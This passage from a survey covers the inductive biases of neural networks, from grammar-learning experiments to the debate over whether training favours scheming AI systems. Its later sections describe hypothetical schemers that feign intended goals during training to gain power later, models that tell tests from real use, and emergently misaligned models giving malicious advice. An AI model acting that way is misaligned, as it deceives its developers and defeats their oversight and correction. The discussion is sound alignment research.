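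Ahuja and colleagues also found that GRUs, a type of recurrent network, learned the structural rule for questions when trained as language models but not when trained with the sequence-to-sequence objective. This weakens the earlier conclusion that a network needs a tree-shaped architecture to learn the rule, since sequential networks had failed partly because of their training objective.

### Why the structural rule might be simpler

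At first sight the word-order rule is simpler, because it only requires finding the first auxiliary. Ahuja and colleagues argue that the comparison changes when a model has to account for every word. They use a Bayesian calculation that scores a grammar G on a set of sentences D by

log p(G | D) = log p(D | G) + log p(G) + constant

The term p(D | G) measures how well the grammar fits the sentences. The prior p(G) is larger for simpler grammars. In the version used, each extra category of phrase halves one factor of the prior, and extra rules also lower the prior.

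They applied this to a task in which a verb must agree with its subject, and compared four grammars. One builds sentences from nested phrases and follows the structural rule. Another generates words from left to right and makes each verb agree with the nearest noun. The other two are a memorized list of sentence types and a one-state grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other. Both agreement rules fit the training data. In the table, values closer to zero are better, and the totals leave out the constant.

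| Grammar | Prior, 120 sentence types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Word-order | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| Memorized list | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the structural grammar fits slightly less well than the word-order grammar but is much simpler. It needs 38 rules instead of the word-order grammar's 63, because it can define a noun phrase once and use it for both subjects and objects. The word-order grammar has to repeat much of that description in each position. With only 12 types, there is little repetition to avoid, and the one-state grammar has the best combined score for fit and simplicity.

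Transformers trained as language models on the 120 types chose the structurally correct verb almost every time. Those trained on the 12 types had no clear preference between the two agreement rules. This matches the calculation, and the ranking held under 49 different settings of the prior. But two datasets are little evidence for a correlation, and they also differ in variety, which could affect training for other reasons. The calculation measures simplicity by the size of a grammar and does not involve a network's weights, so it cannot explain why depth matters or why two runs on the same sentences learn different rules.

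### Sentences that decide between the rules

Ahuja and colleagues found that both rules can exist inside one network. After 15,000 steps, a transformer scored 30% on the questions that distinguish the rules. They switched off selected attention heads, without changing any weights, and obtained one smaller network that scored 100% and another that scored 0%. Both smaller networks still existed at the end of training. The search for heads used 100 of the test sentences, but the same search failed on untrained networks, which suggests that it did not create the rules.

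When the researchers added 10,000 training examples that fitted only the structural rule, they could no longer find a smaller network that used word order. Adding examples that fitted only the word-order rule had the opposite effect. Ambiguous data therefore seem to sustain both rules.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the choice between the rules to the copying examples. They distinguished two types of sentence:

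- In a **centre-embedded** sentence, a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The dog that can bark will run".
- In a **right-branching** sentence, the extra clause comes at the end, as in "The dog will chase the cat that can climb".

In right-branching sentences, a verb follows its subject closely, so nearby words are enough to predict it. Centre-embedded sentences require the network to keep track of the subject across a clause of varying length. Qin and colleagues changed only the sentences to be copied, keeping the question examples, the transformer and the language modelling objective the same, and trained 50 networks with different random seeds on each version. Every network scored 100% on ordinary test sentences, but none of the 50 trained without centre-embedded sentences learned the structural rule. When all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, the networks strongly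 favoured that rule.

Mixing the two types made the outcome unpredictable. In many runs, the score kept rising and falling long after training accuracy had levelled off, so the final score depended on when training stopped. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in score between checkpoints taken every 2,000 steps. The runs that settled ended at either 0% or 100%. When 10% of the copied sentences were right-branching, the stable runs divided between these two outcomes.

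Variety in the training sentences also helped networks settle on a general rule, and the mix of sentence types determined which rule they learned. When the centre-embedded sentences had fewer than five different grammatical trees among them, training was stable, but the networks memorized the structures they had seen and could not extend the rule to others. With 5 to 20 trees, training became unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the structural rule. When 99% of the sentences were right-branching, the same increase in variety among the other 1% led networks to the word-order rule instead.

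### Same recipe, different rule

If the data and the objective leave several solutions open, the random seed can decide between them. McCoy and colleagues' SRNs with attention by content scored from 17% to 90% on questions, depending on the seed. This is usually called *underspecification*, meaning that the training setup, including the checks on ordinary test data, does not determine how the model behaves elsewhere. A 2022 paper by D'Amour and colleagues discusses the problems underspecification causes for machine learning.

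It also occurs with natural text. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained transformer, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added output layer and the order of the training examples.

On ordinary test examples, the 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. Accuracy varied much more on sentence pairs that swap the subject and object, ranging from 0% to 66% with an average of 19%. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words appear will answer that it does. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best model had not learned this distinction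 reliably.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss landscape has many minima that are equally easy to reach. Later work supports a version of this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that models that relied on shared words and models that made better use of syntax lay in separate low-loss regions. All 100 models had the same loss landscape, so the random choices determined which region a run reached.

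Differences between seeds do not always matter this much. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million weights and found that training followed a highly consistent course. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the predictions of such runs differed. The predictions first became more alike, then less alike. In larger models they later became more alike again, but in the smallest they did not. Predictions that are consistent on average are compatible with the BERT results, where models agreed on most ordinary examples and differed on unusual ones.

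Network size can also change how often training finds each solution. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks to add numbers and tested them on longer numbers. Runs tended to either clearly succeed or clearly fail. As the networks became wider or deeper, average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could mistake a change in the odds of success for an ability that appears at a certain size.

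### What language models find easy to learn

The experiments on questions use tiny vocabularies and artificial sentences. Models trained on more natural text do not show as clear a bias towards structure. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on limited amounts of text generalize from surface patterns more than from structure, across several models, benchmarks and training datasets. It concludes that consistently good results still require far more text than a child hears. Current models therefore leave open whether a learner needs an innate bias specific to language.

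Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested whether evidence for a structural rule in one language helps in another. They trained a small GPT-2 on a first language, either with or without sentences that separate structure from word order, and then on English text without such sentences. The model then had to choose the grammatical sentence from pairs that differed in verb agreement, where guessing scores 50%.

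| First language | Without structural evidence | With structural evidence |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The benefit was small even when both stages used English. It disappeared when the researchers gave the English words different symbols in the second stage, so the models had not learned a structural preference independent of particular words. McCoy and colleagues had found a similar limit when they trained one GRU on both questions and tenses. Clear evidence for the structural rule in questions raised the GRU's score on tenses only from 4% to 17%. The score reached 99% when both tasks used the same auxiliaries, but the researchers attribute this to examples of verb agreement in the question data.

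Researchers also debate whether language models learn human languages more easily than "impossible" ones, which are languages altered to follow rules that no human language has. Kallini and colleagues reported in 2024 that models learned English more efficiently than impossible variants of it. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the method to other languages and found no consistent separation between real and impossible ones. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that models learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English, and that the harder ones were difficult only because they were more complex or random.

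Futrell and Mahowald argue in their reply to critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), that models may have useful biases not specific to language, such as a tendency to rely on nearby words. That tendency could help with most sentences but favour the wrong rule for questions about barking dogs. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes varying architectures, training data and objectives to find which biases separate real languages from impossible ones. The experiments on questions show why such a study would need to vary these three factors separately and repeat each combination with many seeds.

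### Which comparisons isolate a cause

| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| Centre-embedded or right-branching sentences to copy (Qin and colleagues) | Data |
| Early or late in the same run (Murty and colleagues) | Training time |
| Two to ten layers (Murty and colleagues) | Depth, and with it the number of weights |
| Language modelling or prefix modelling, with the same attention (Ahuja and colleagues) | Objective |
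| Language modelling or sequence-to-sequence transformers (Ahuja and colleagues) | Objective and architecture |
| Tree network with correct trees or ordinary sequential network (McCoy and colleagues) | Architecture and grammatical information |

The evidence isolates the effect of the data best. Qin and colleagues changed only the copied sentences, and the result held across 50 seeds. But they used a single objective that had already worked well, so their experiment doesn't show that data is the most important factor in general. McCoy and colleagues also trained sequential networks to copy centre-embedded sentences, and most still learned the word-order rule. Ahuja and colleagues' sequence-to-sequence transformers copied such sentences too and did no better on questions. Centre-embedded sentences lead to the structural rule much more reliably when the network predicts them word by word than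 when it only copies them.

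## The dispute over whether training favours scheming AI systems

Transformers trained on simple questions could learn either of two rules, and testing them on a new kind of sentence revealed which one they had learned. Some AI safety researchers worry about a similar ambiguity that would be harder to detect. Suppose developers train a capable AI system by rewarding it for being helpful and honest. The resulting system might have the goal of being helpful and honest. It might instead have an unrelated goal, recognize that it is in training, and behave well so that the developers leave its goal unchanged and deploy it. If both kinds of system behave identically throughout training, they receive the same reward, so the objective alone does not determine which one training produces.

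An AI system with a hidden goal is scheming if it pretends during training to have the goals its developers intended, in order to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether AI systems will do this and which properties of training would make it likely.

### Four models with the same reward

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of activity over which it earns reward. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that could all score highly:

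| Kind of model | Goal | Why it collects coins |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in this episode | Coins are its goal |
| Misgeneralized model | Something that closely tracks coins, such as shiny yellow objects | Coins are shiny and yellow |
| Reward seeker | The reward for this episode | Coins bring reward |
| Schemer | Something beyond the episode, such as as many paperclips as possible over all time | A high score helps it pursue paperclips later |

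He then distinguishes two ways a property such as simplicity could affect the choice between them. It could contribute to reward, for example if a simpler goal takes up fewer weights and leaves more for the task. Or it could be an "extra criterion", which training favours even between models with equal reward. Gradient descent's bias towards small weights in the linear networks was an extra criterion, because no term in the objective produced it. If simplicity only contributes to reward, we can predict the result by asking which model scores highest, but if it is an extra criterion, we also need to know the inductive biases of training.

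### The counting argument

Carlsmith sets out a basic argument for expecting schemers:

1. To score highly, a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal, closely tied to what training rewards.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode. Paperclips, staples and happiness would all give it a reason to perform well now.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers among the models that score highly.
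4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second step assumes that scheming makes sense as a strategy. Carlsmith states that this requires good performance to actually protect the model's goal. He is also unsure about the last step, and calls the version that relies on it the "strict" counting argument, which treats SGD as equally likely to reach every high-scoring model. SGD may instead favour a less common kind of model, just as someone who prefers Mexican food may choose a Mexican restaurant in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

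Training can also narrow down the options more than the strict argument implies. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of goals that remain. Avoiding the schemers then takes about 100 steps, which is few in a large training run. But these steps help only if training favours the non-schemer, which it won't do if both models give the same answers and neither has any other advantage. Carlsmith thinks the non-schemer may have an advantage in speed, since a schemer has to use computation for its plans, and he calls this a key source of hope.

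Carlsmith finds the "hazy" version of the counting argument most convincing. He reasons that a model could become a schemer in many ways and still score highly, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids schemers. The argument rests on uncertainty about the biases of training, not on the premise that they favour schemers. He describes it as informal and unprincipled.

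### The same count predicts that networks will not generalize

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits, meaning that it fits the training data but fails on new data, can do almost anything on new inputs. Far more functions overfit than generalize, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

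Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums has about 430 million digits. Of the functions that get all 992 training pairs right, only about one in 10 to the power of 185 million also gets more than half of all pairs right. The trained network generalized, although a learner that chose at random among the functions that fit the training data would practically never do so.

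Chiang and colleagues' experiment with a poisoned loss showed that networks can overfit, so an inability to overfit doesn't explain why they generalize. Belrose and Pope cite a similar experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, in which the overfitted networks were usually close in weight space to the networks that SGD finds. The counting argument also predicts that wider networks generalize worse, because they can represent more functions, but in practice they usually generalize better.

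Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when we know of no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we list only "it happens" and "it does not happen", the rule gives every event a probability of 50%. They reject the hazy argument for the same reason, since there also seem to be many ways to overfit. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI systems is perhaps 0.1% or less.

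If the strict argument counts functions, the addition example refutes it by showing that SGD does not choose evenly among functions that fit the data. The example gives much less support to the figure of 0.1%, because a capable schemer would also do well on ordinary new inputs, so a bias against overfitting is not automatically a bias against scheming. We would need to know what the bias is and then work out how it affects the probability of scheming. Before anyone had trained large networks, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability, even though the guess would have been wrong. The hazy argument likewise gives scheming a substantial probability, and it weakens as we learn more about the biases.

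### Counting programs or weights

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, argues that a repaired counting argument would have to compare the volume of weight space that leads to scheming with the volume that does not, taking account of the many weight settings that compute the same function. The number of such settings can differ greatly between functions. In the small ReLU network described earlier, a function that needed one unit had over 100 times as many weight settings as one that needed four.

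In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had argued that scheming is likely. Turner reports that Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid but said his own arguments had always concerned weight settings or computer programs. Counting programs does not predict overfitting. For example, if programs are 1,000 bits long and a general rule for addition takes 100 bits, the other 900 can have any value, which gives 2⁹⁰⁰ programs. If a table of memorized answers takes 600 bits, at most 2⁴⁰⁰ programs contain it, whatever they do on new inputs, so the general rule is at least 2⁵⁰⁰ times as common.

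This answers the addition example but does not establish that schemers are common. Turner points out that Hubinger himself accepts that nobody understands weight space well enough to count schemers there. Turner considers counting abstract programs even less relevant than counting functions, since functions are at least related to neural networks.

Researchers can measure part of what a count over weights needs. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of the region of weight space around a trained network in which its behaviour stays similar. To apply this to scheming, researchers would need examples of both scheming and non-scheming models, and would have to account for all the separate regions in which each kind occurs.

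### Which simplicity?

Programs with short descriptions take up the largest share when we count programs, so the counting argument becomes an argument about simplicity. A schemer can have whichever long-term goal is simplest, while a non-schemer needs a goal tied to its training. Schemers could therefore have an advantage if training favours simple models.

Carlsmith complains that such arguments often leave "simplicity" vague. One definition is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a programming language such as Python, but that length depends on the language. Theorists often ignore this because any general-purpose language can imitate another with a translator of fixed length, so switching languages changes the measure by at most a constant. But a constant of a few hundred bits could change which of two goals counts as simpler if they differ by 50 bits. Carlsmith does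 not want to assume what he calls simplicity realism, the view that all these measures track one objective simplicity.

He prefers to count the weights a network uses to encode an algorithm, since SGD has a limited number of weights to work with. He also warns against calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable. On that definition, simple hypotheses are more probable whatever biases training has, so saying that they are more probable gives no information about neural networks.

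By the measure he prefers, the saving looks small. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. That makes a million weights per concept, or one millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to pass as honest. The saving can come only from how the model selects one of its existing concepts as a goal. If it has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to identify any one of them. At one weight per bit, the saving is at most about 50 weights.

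Whether 50 weights matter depends on Carlsmith's earlier distinction. If simplicity helps only by freeing weights that the model can use to score higher, freeing 50 out of a trillion makes almost no difference. But if training samples solutions in proportion to their volume, each extra bit that a solution must fix halves its chance of being sampled, so 50 extra bits reduce that chance by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

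We can combine counting and simplicity in a toy calculation. Let h be the number of bits needed to select an acceptable goal for a non-schemer, and s the number needed for a schemer's extra reasoning about when to behave and when to act on its real goal.

1. The non-schemer must fix h bits, so its share of the programs is 2⁻ʰ.
2. A schemer with one particular goal of g bits must fix g + s bits, so its share is 2⁻⁽ᵍ⁺ˢ⁾.
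3. If all 2ᵍ possible goals motivate scheming, the schemers' combined share is 2ᵍ × 2⁻⁽ᵍ⁺ˢ⁾ = 2⁻ˢ.
4. Schemers are therefore 2ʰ⁻ˢ times as common as non-schemers.

The number of possible goals cancels out. With h = 50, schemers are about a million times as common as non-schemers if s = 30, but non-schemers are about a billion times as common if s = 80. Nobody has measured h or s in a real network, so we can't use this version of the argument to predict which kind of model to expect.

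People disagree about how large s is. In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader argues that s is small because a very capable AI would already be able to plan and deceive, so these abilities should not count against the schemer. The same reader accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story. Carlsmith adds that a schemer's reasoning might need extra weights as well as extra time.

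Carlsmith also notes an odd prediction that follows if training selects strongly for the simplest possible goal and the path of training does not matter. A model trained to collect coins might then end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, just because that goal was the simplest. He doubts this, and stories about scheming usually involve goals with some connection to training.

### Whether goals are the right thing to count

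Belrose and Pope also object to applying a restricted version of the indifference principle to goals. The philosopher Michael Huemer limits the principle to quantities that explain others, so applying it to goals would mean assuming that an AI's goal explains its behaviour, as if the model had a slot for a goal and a separate engine that pursued whatever was in the slot. Belrose and Pope think training rarely produces such a design, because an engine that can serve any goal has to retain a lot of information irrelevant to its current goal. In their view, networks learn many context-dependent habits, and a goal is our summary of the resulting behaviour.

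They argue that even an explicit internal goal may not lead to scheming. A hospital system, for example, might ask a language model for many operation plans and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would find one that exploits the classifier's errors, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It would have no particular reason to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital.

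Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. In a pond where the dots are nearly always flies, the frog behaves the same either way, but an experimenter can show it a dot that is not a fly and see whether it snaps. Similarly, even if goals only summarize behaviour, as Belrose and Pope believe, we still want to know how an AI will behave when it has an opportunity that never came up in training. They list this as an open question.

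*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, uses a geometry puzzle to question any uniform choice among goals. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a chord (a line joining two points on the circle) is drawn at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we randomly choose its end points, 1/2 if we randomly choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we randomly choose its midpoint. "Random" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify the process. The post still accepts that counting gives some reason for uncertainty about an AI's goals.

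One reader replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of defining the space of possible goals. The post's author answered that this is the same kind of counting argument, applied to ways of defining the space instead of to goals. By similar reasoning, most DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it no legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. We need to know how the selection process works.

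### Whether the path of training matters

All the versions of the counting argument so far compare finished models, which makes sense only if the route training takes has little effect on the result. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. If path dependence is high, small changes to training can greatly affect how the finished model generalizes. We would then need to study the order in which a network learns its features, and changes early in training could be especially effective.

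The order in which a model acquires its goals and an understanding of its situation could affect whether it schemes. If it acquires a long-term goal before it understands that it is in training, it may later start to behave well to protect that goal. If it acquires the intended goal first, it has no conflicting goal to hide by the time it understands its situation. In his talk, Hubinger considers both high and low path dependence because he thinks we do not understand the biases well enough to choose between them.

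Evidence from the simpler cases is mixed on how much the path training takes affects the solution it reaches. In a three-layer diagonal network, the starting weights could determine which of two sparse solutions training reached, and copies of BERT that differed only in random choices handled unusual sentences very differently. But 50 training runs of small language models followed a highly consistent course. *Same features, different encodings* (2025) tests the effect of the path more directly on three tasks, including modular addition and MNIST. It compares networks that learn a task steadily with networks that grok the same task, so that any difference in what they learn can be traced to the path.

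Repeating training with new random seeds is not enough to measure path dependence, because a deliberate change to training could produce a different result even if every seed gave the same one. Neyshabur's fully connected networks learned dense filters with ordinary SGD, but local filters when training included a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. Similarly, a small intervention might prevent scheming even if scheming occurred in every unmodified run.

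### Data as the main lever

Developers usually change a network's goals by changing what it learns from, and rarely by redesigning the network. They may train it on examples of good answers, people's judgements of which answer is better, or answers written to follow a set of principles. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment methods therefore work by shaping the training data, and that we need to understand how data determine a model's internal structure and how it generalizes.

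The discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay mentions an experiment that shows how effective this can be. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a network to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the network learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin to random positions in about 2% of training episodes largely fixed the problem. Counting possible goals would not have predicted this, since countless strange goals would also have fitted the extra episodes.

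Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes how the amount of data can change which solution is preferred. Imagine sampling weights at random in proportion to e^(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss. A region of weights around a solution competes with other regions as follows:

1. Weights whose loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n contribute little, so what counts is the volume of weights within about 1/n of its loss.
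2. Near a solution, the volume within a tolerance ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², both weights matter and λ = 1. If it is w₁², the other weight is free and λ = 1/2.
3. The region's total share is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives a cost of nL + λ log n, and the region with the lowest cost has the largest share.

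A simple but less accurate solution can have the lower free energy and so be preferred. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 10, while a more accurate one has L = 0.10 and λ = 50. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution has the lower free energy, about 179 compared with 445. With 100,000 examples, the accurate one does, at about 10,576 compared with 11,115. A model might therefore learn a crude version of the intended behaviour if the data contain too few examples that separate it from the exact version. Simplicity has a definite meaning here, which depends on the architecture and the data, not on a programming language. But the theory describes random sampling, and SGD can behave differently, as Peleg and Hein found.

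The risk of scheming may also depend on the training objective. Turner limits his criticism to models trained to predict text and then lightly trained on human feedback. When a reader asked about very long training that rewards a system for achieving outcomes in many environments, he agreed that this was more dangerous and could be a very bad idea, though he did not think it would obviously lead to disaster. Evidence about the biases of text prediction may therefore be of little use for judging systems trained mostly on outcomes.

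### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Some experiments on language models bear more directly on what kind of character training produces. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. Some of the models then also gave malicious advice and expressed hostility towards humans in conversations unrelated to code. The behaviour did not generalize in this way when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

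A narrow solution, in which the model writes insecure code but otherwise behaves as before, would also fit the original training data. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why training on narrow harmful data leads to the broad solution instead. They found narrow solutions by adding a penalty to the training objective for changes in the model's answers on other subjects. This confirmed that the network could represent such solutions and that training could reach them.

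When they compared the two solutions, the broad one was more efficient, reaching a lower loss for a change of a given size, and more stable, since its loss rose less when they perturbed it. Both measures have counterparts in the simpler cases. Efficiency resembles the sum of squared weights, which determined which solution the linear networks learned. Stability is related to volume, because a solution that tolerates larger perturbations tends to fill a larger region of weight space.

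These models are not schemers, because they misbehave openly and nothing suggests that they are protecting a hidden goal. The experiments are still useful for the dispute because they measure which solution training finds instead of counting the possible solutions. They also weaken the idea that models generalize as their developers want. When the network was trained on insecure code, the broad solution was easier to learn than the one a person might expect, which would affect only code.

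### What architecture might change

The experiments on narrow training varied the data and the objective. Betley and colleagues found the effect in several language models, but those models also differed in size and training data, so comparing them does not isolate the role of architecture. The arguments for and against scheming discussed here rely on inferences about architecture from results on simpler tasks, since none of them draws on an experiment that changed only the architecture and then measured a model's goals.

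Belrose and Pope describe modern deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, which would make the long chains of reasoning involved in scheming hard to carry out. This might limit what a network can do in a single pass. But a language model that writes out its reasoning runs the network again for every word, so it can follow a much longer chain, although developers may then be able to read the reasoning.

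They also infer that training disfavours schemers because networks tend to learn low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when the input changes a little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. Architecture affects this bias in small networks, where Teney and colleagues found that ReLU units favoured simpler functions than sine units did. It is less clear what counts as a small change for a language model. Adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but reverses its meaning, and a useful model must respond to it. A model that has learned to recognize when it is being tested may likewise represent tests and real use very differently, even if the texts look similar.

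The coin game is a simple place to start testing the effect of architecture. Researchers could train convolutional and attention-based networks on the same levels with the same reward, using many seeds, and compare how often each network goes to the coin when the coin has been moved. They could also measure how many episodes with a moved coin each network needs before it learns to follow the coin. These experiments would test for a misgeneralized goal, but scheming would be harder to test because it requires a model that understands its own training.
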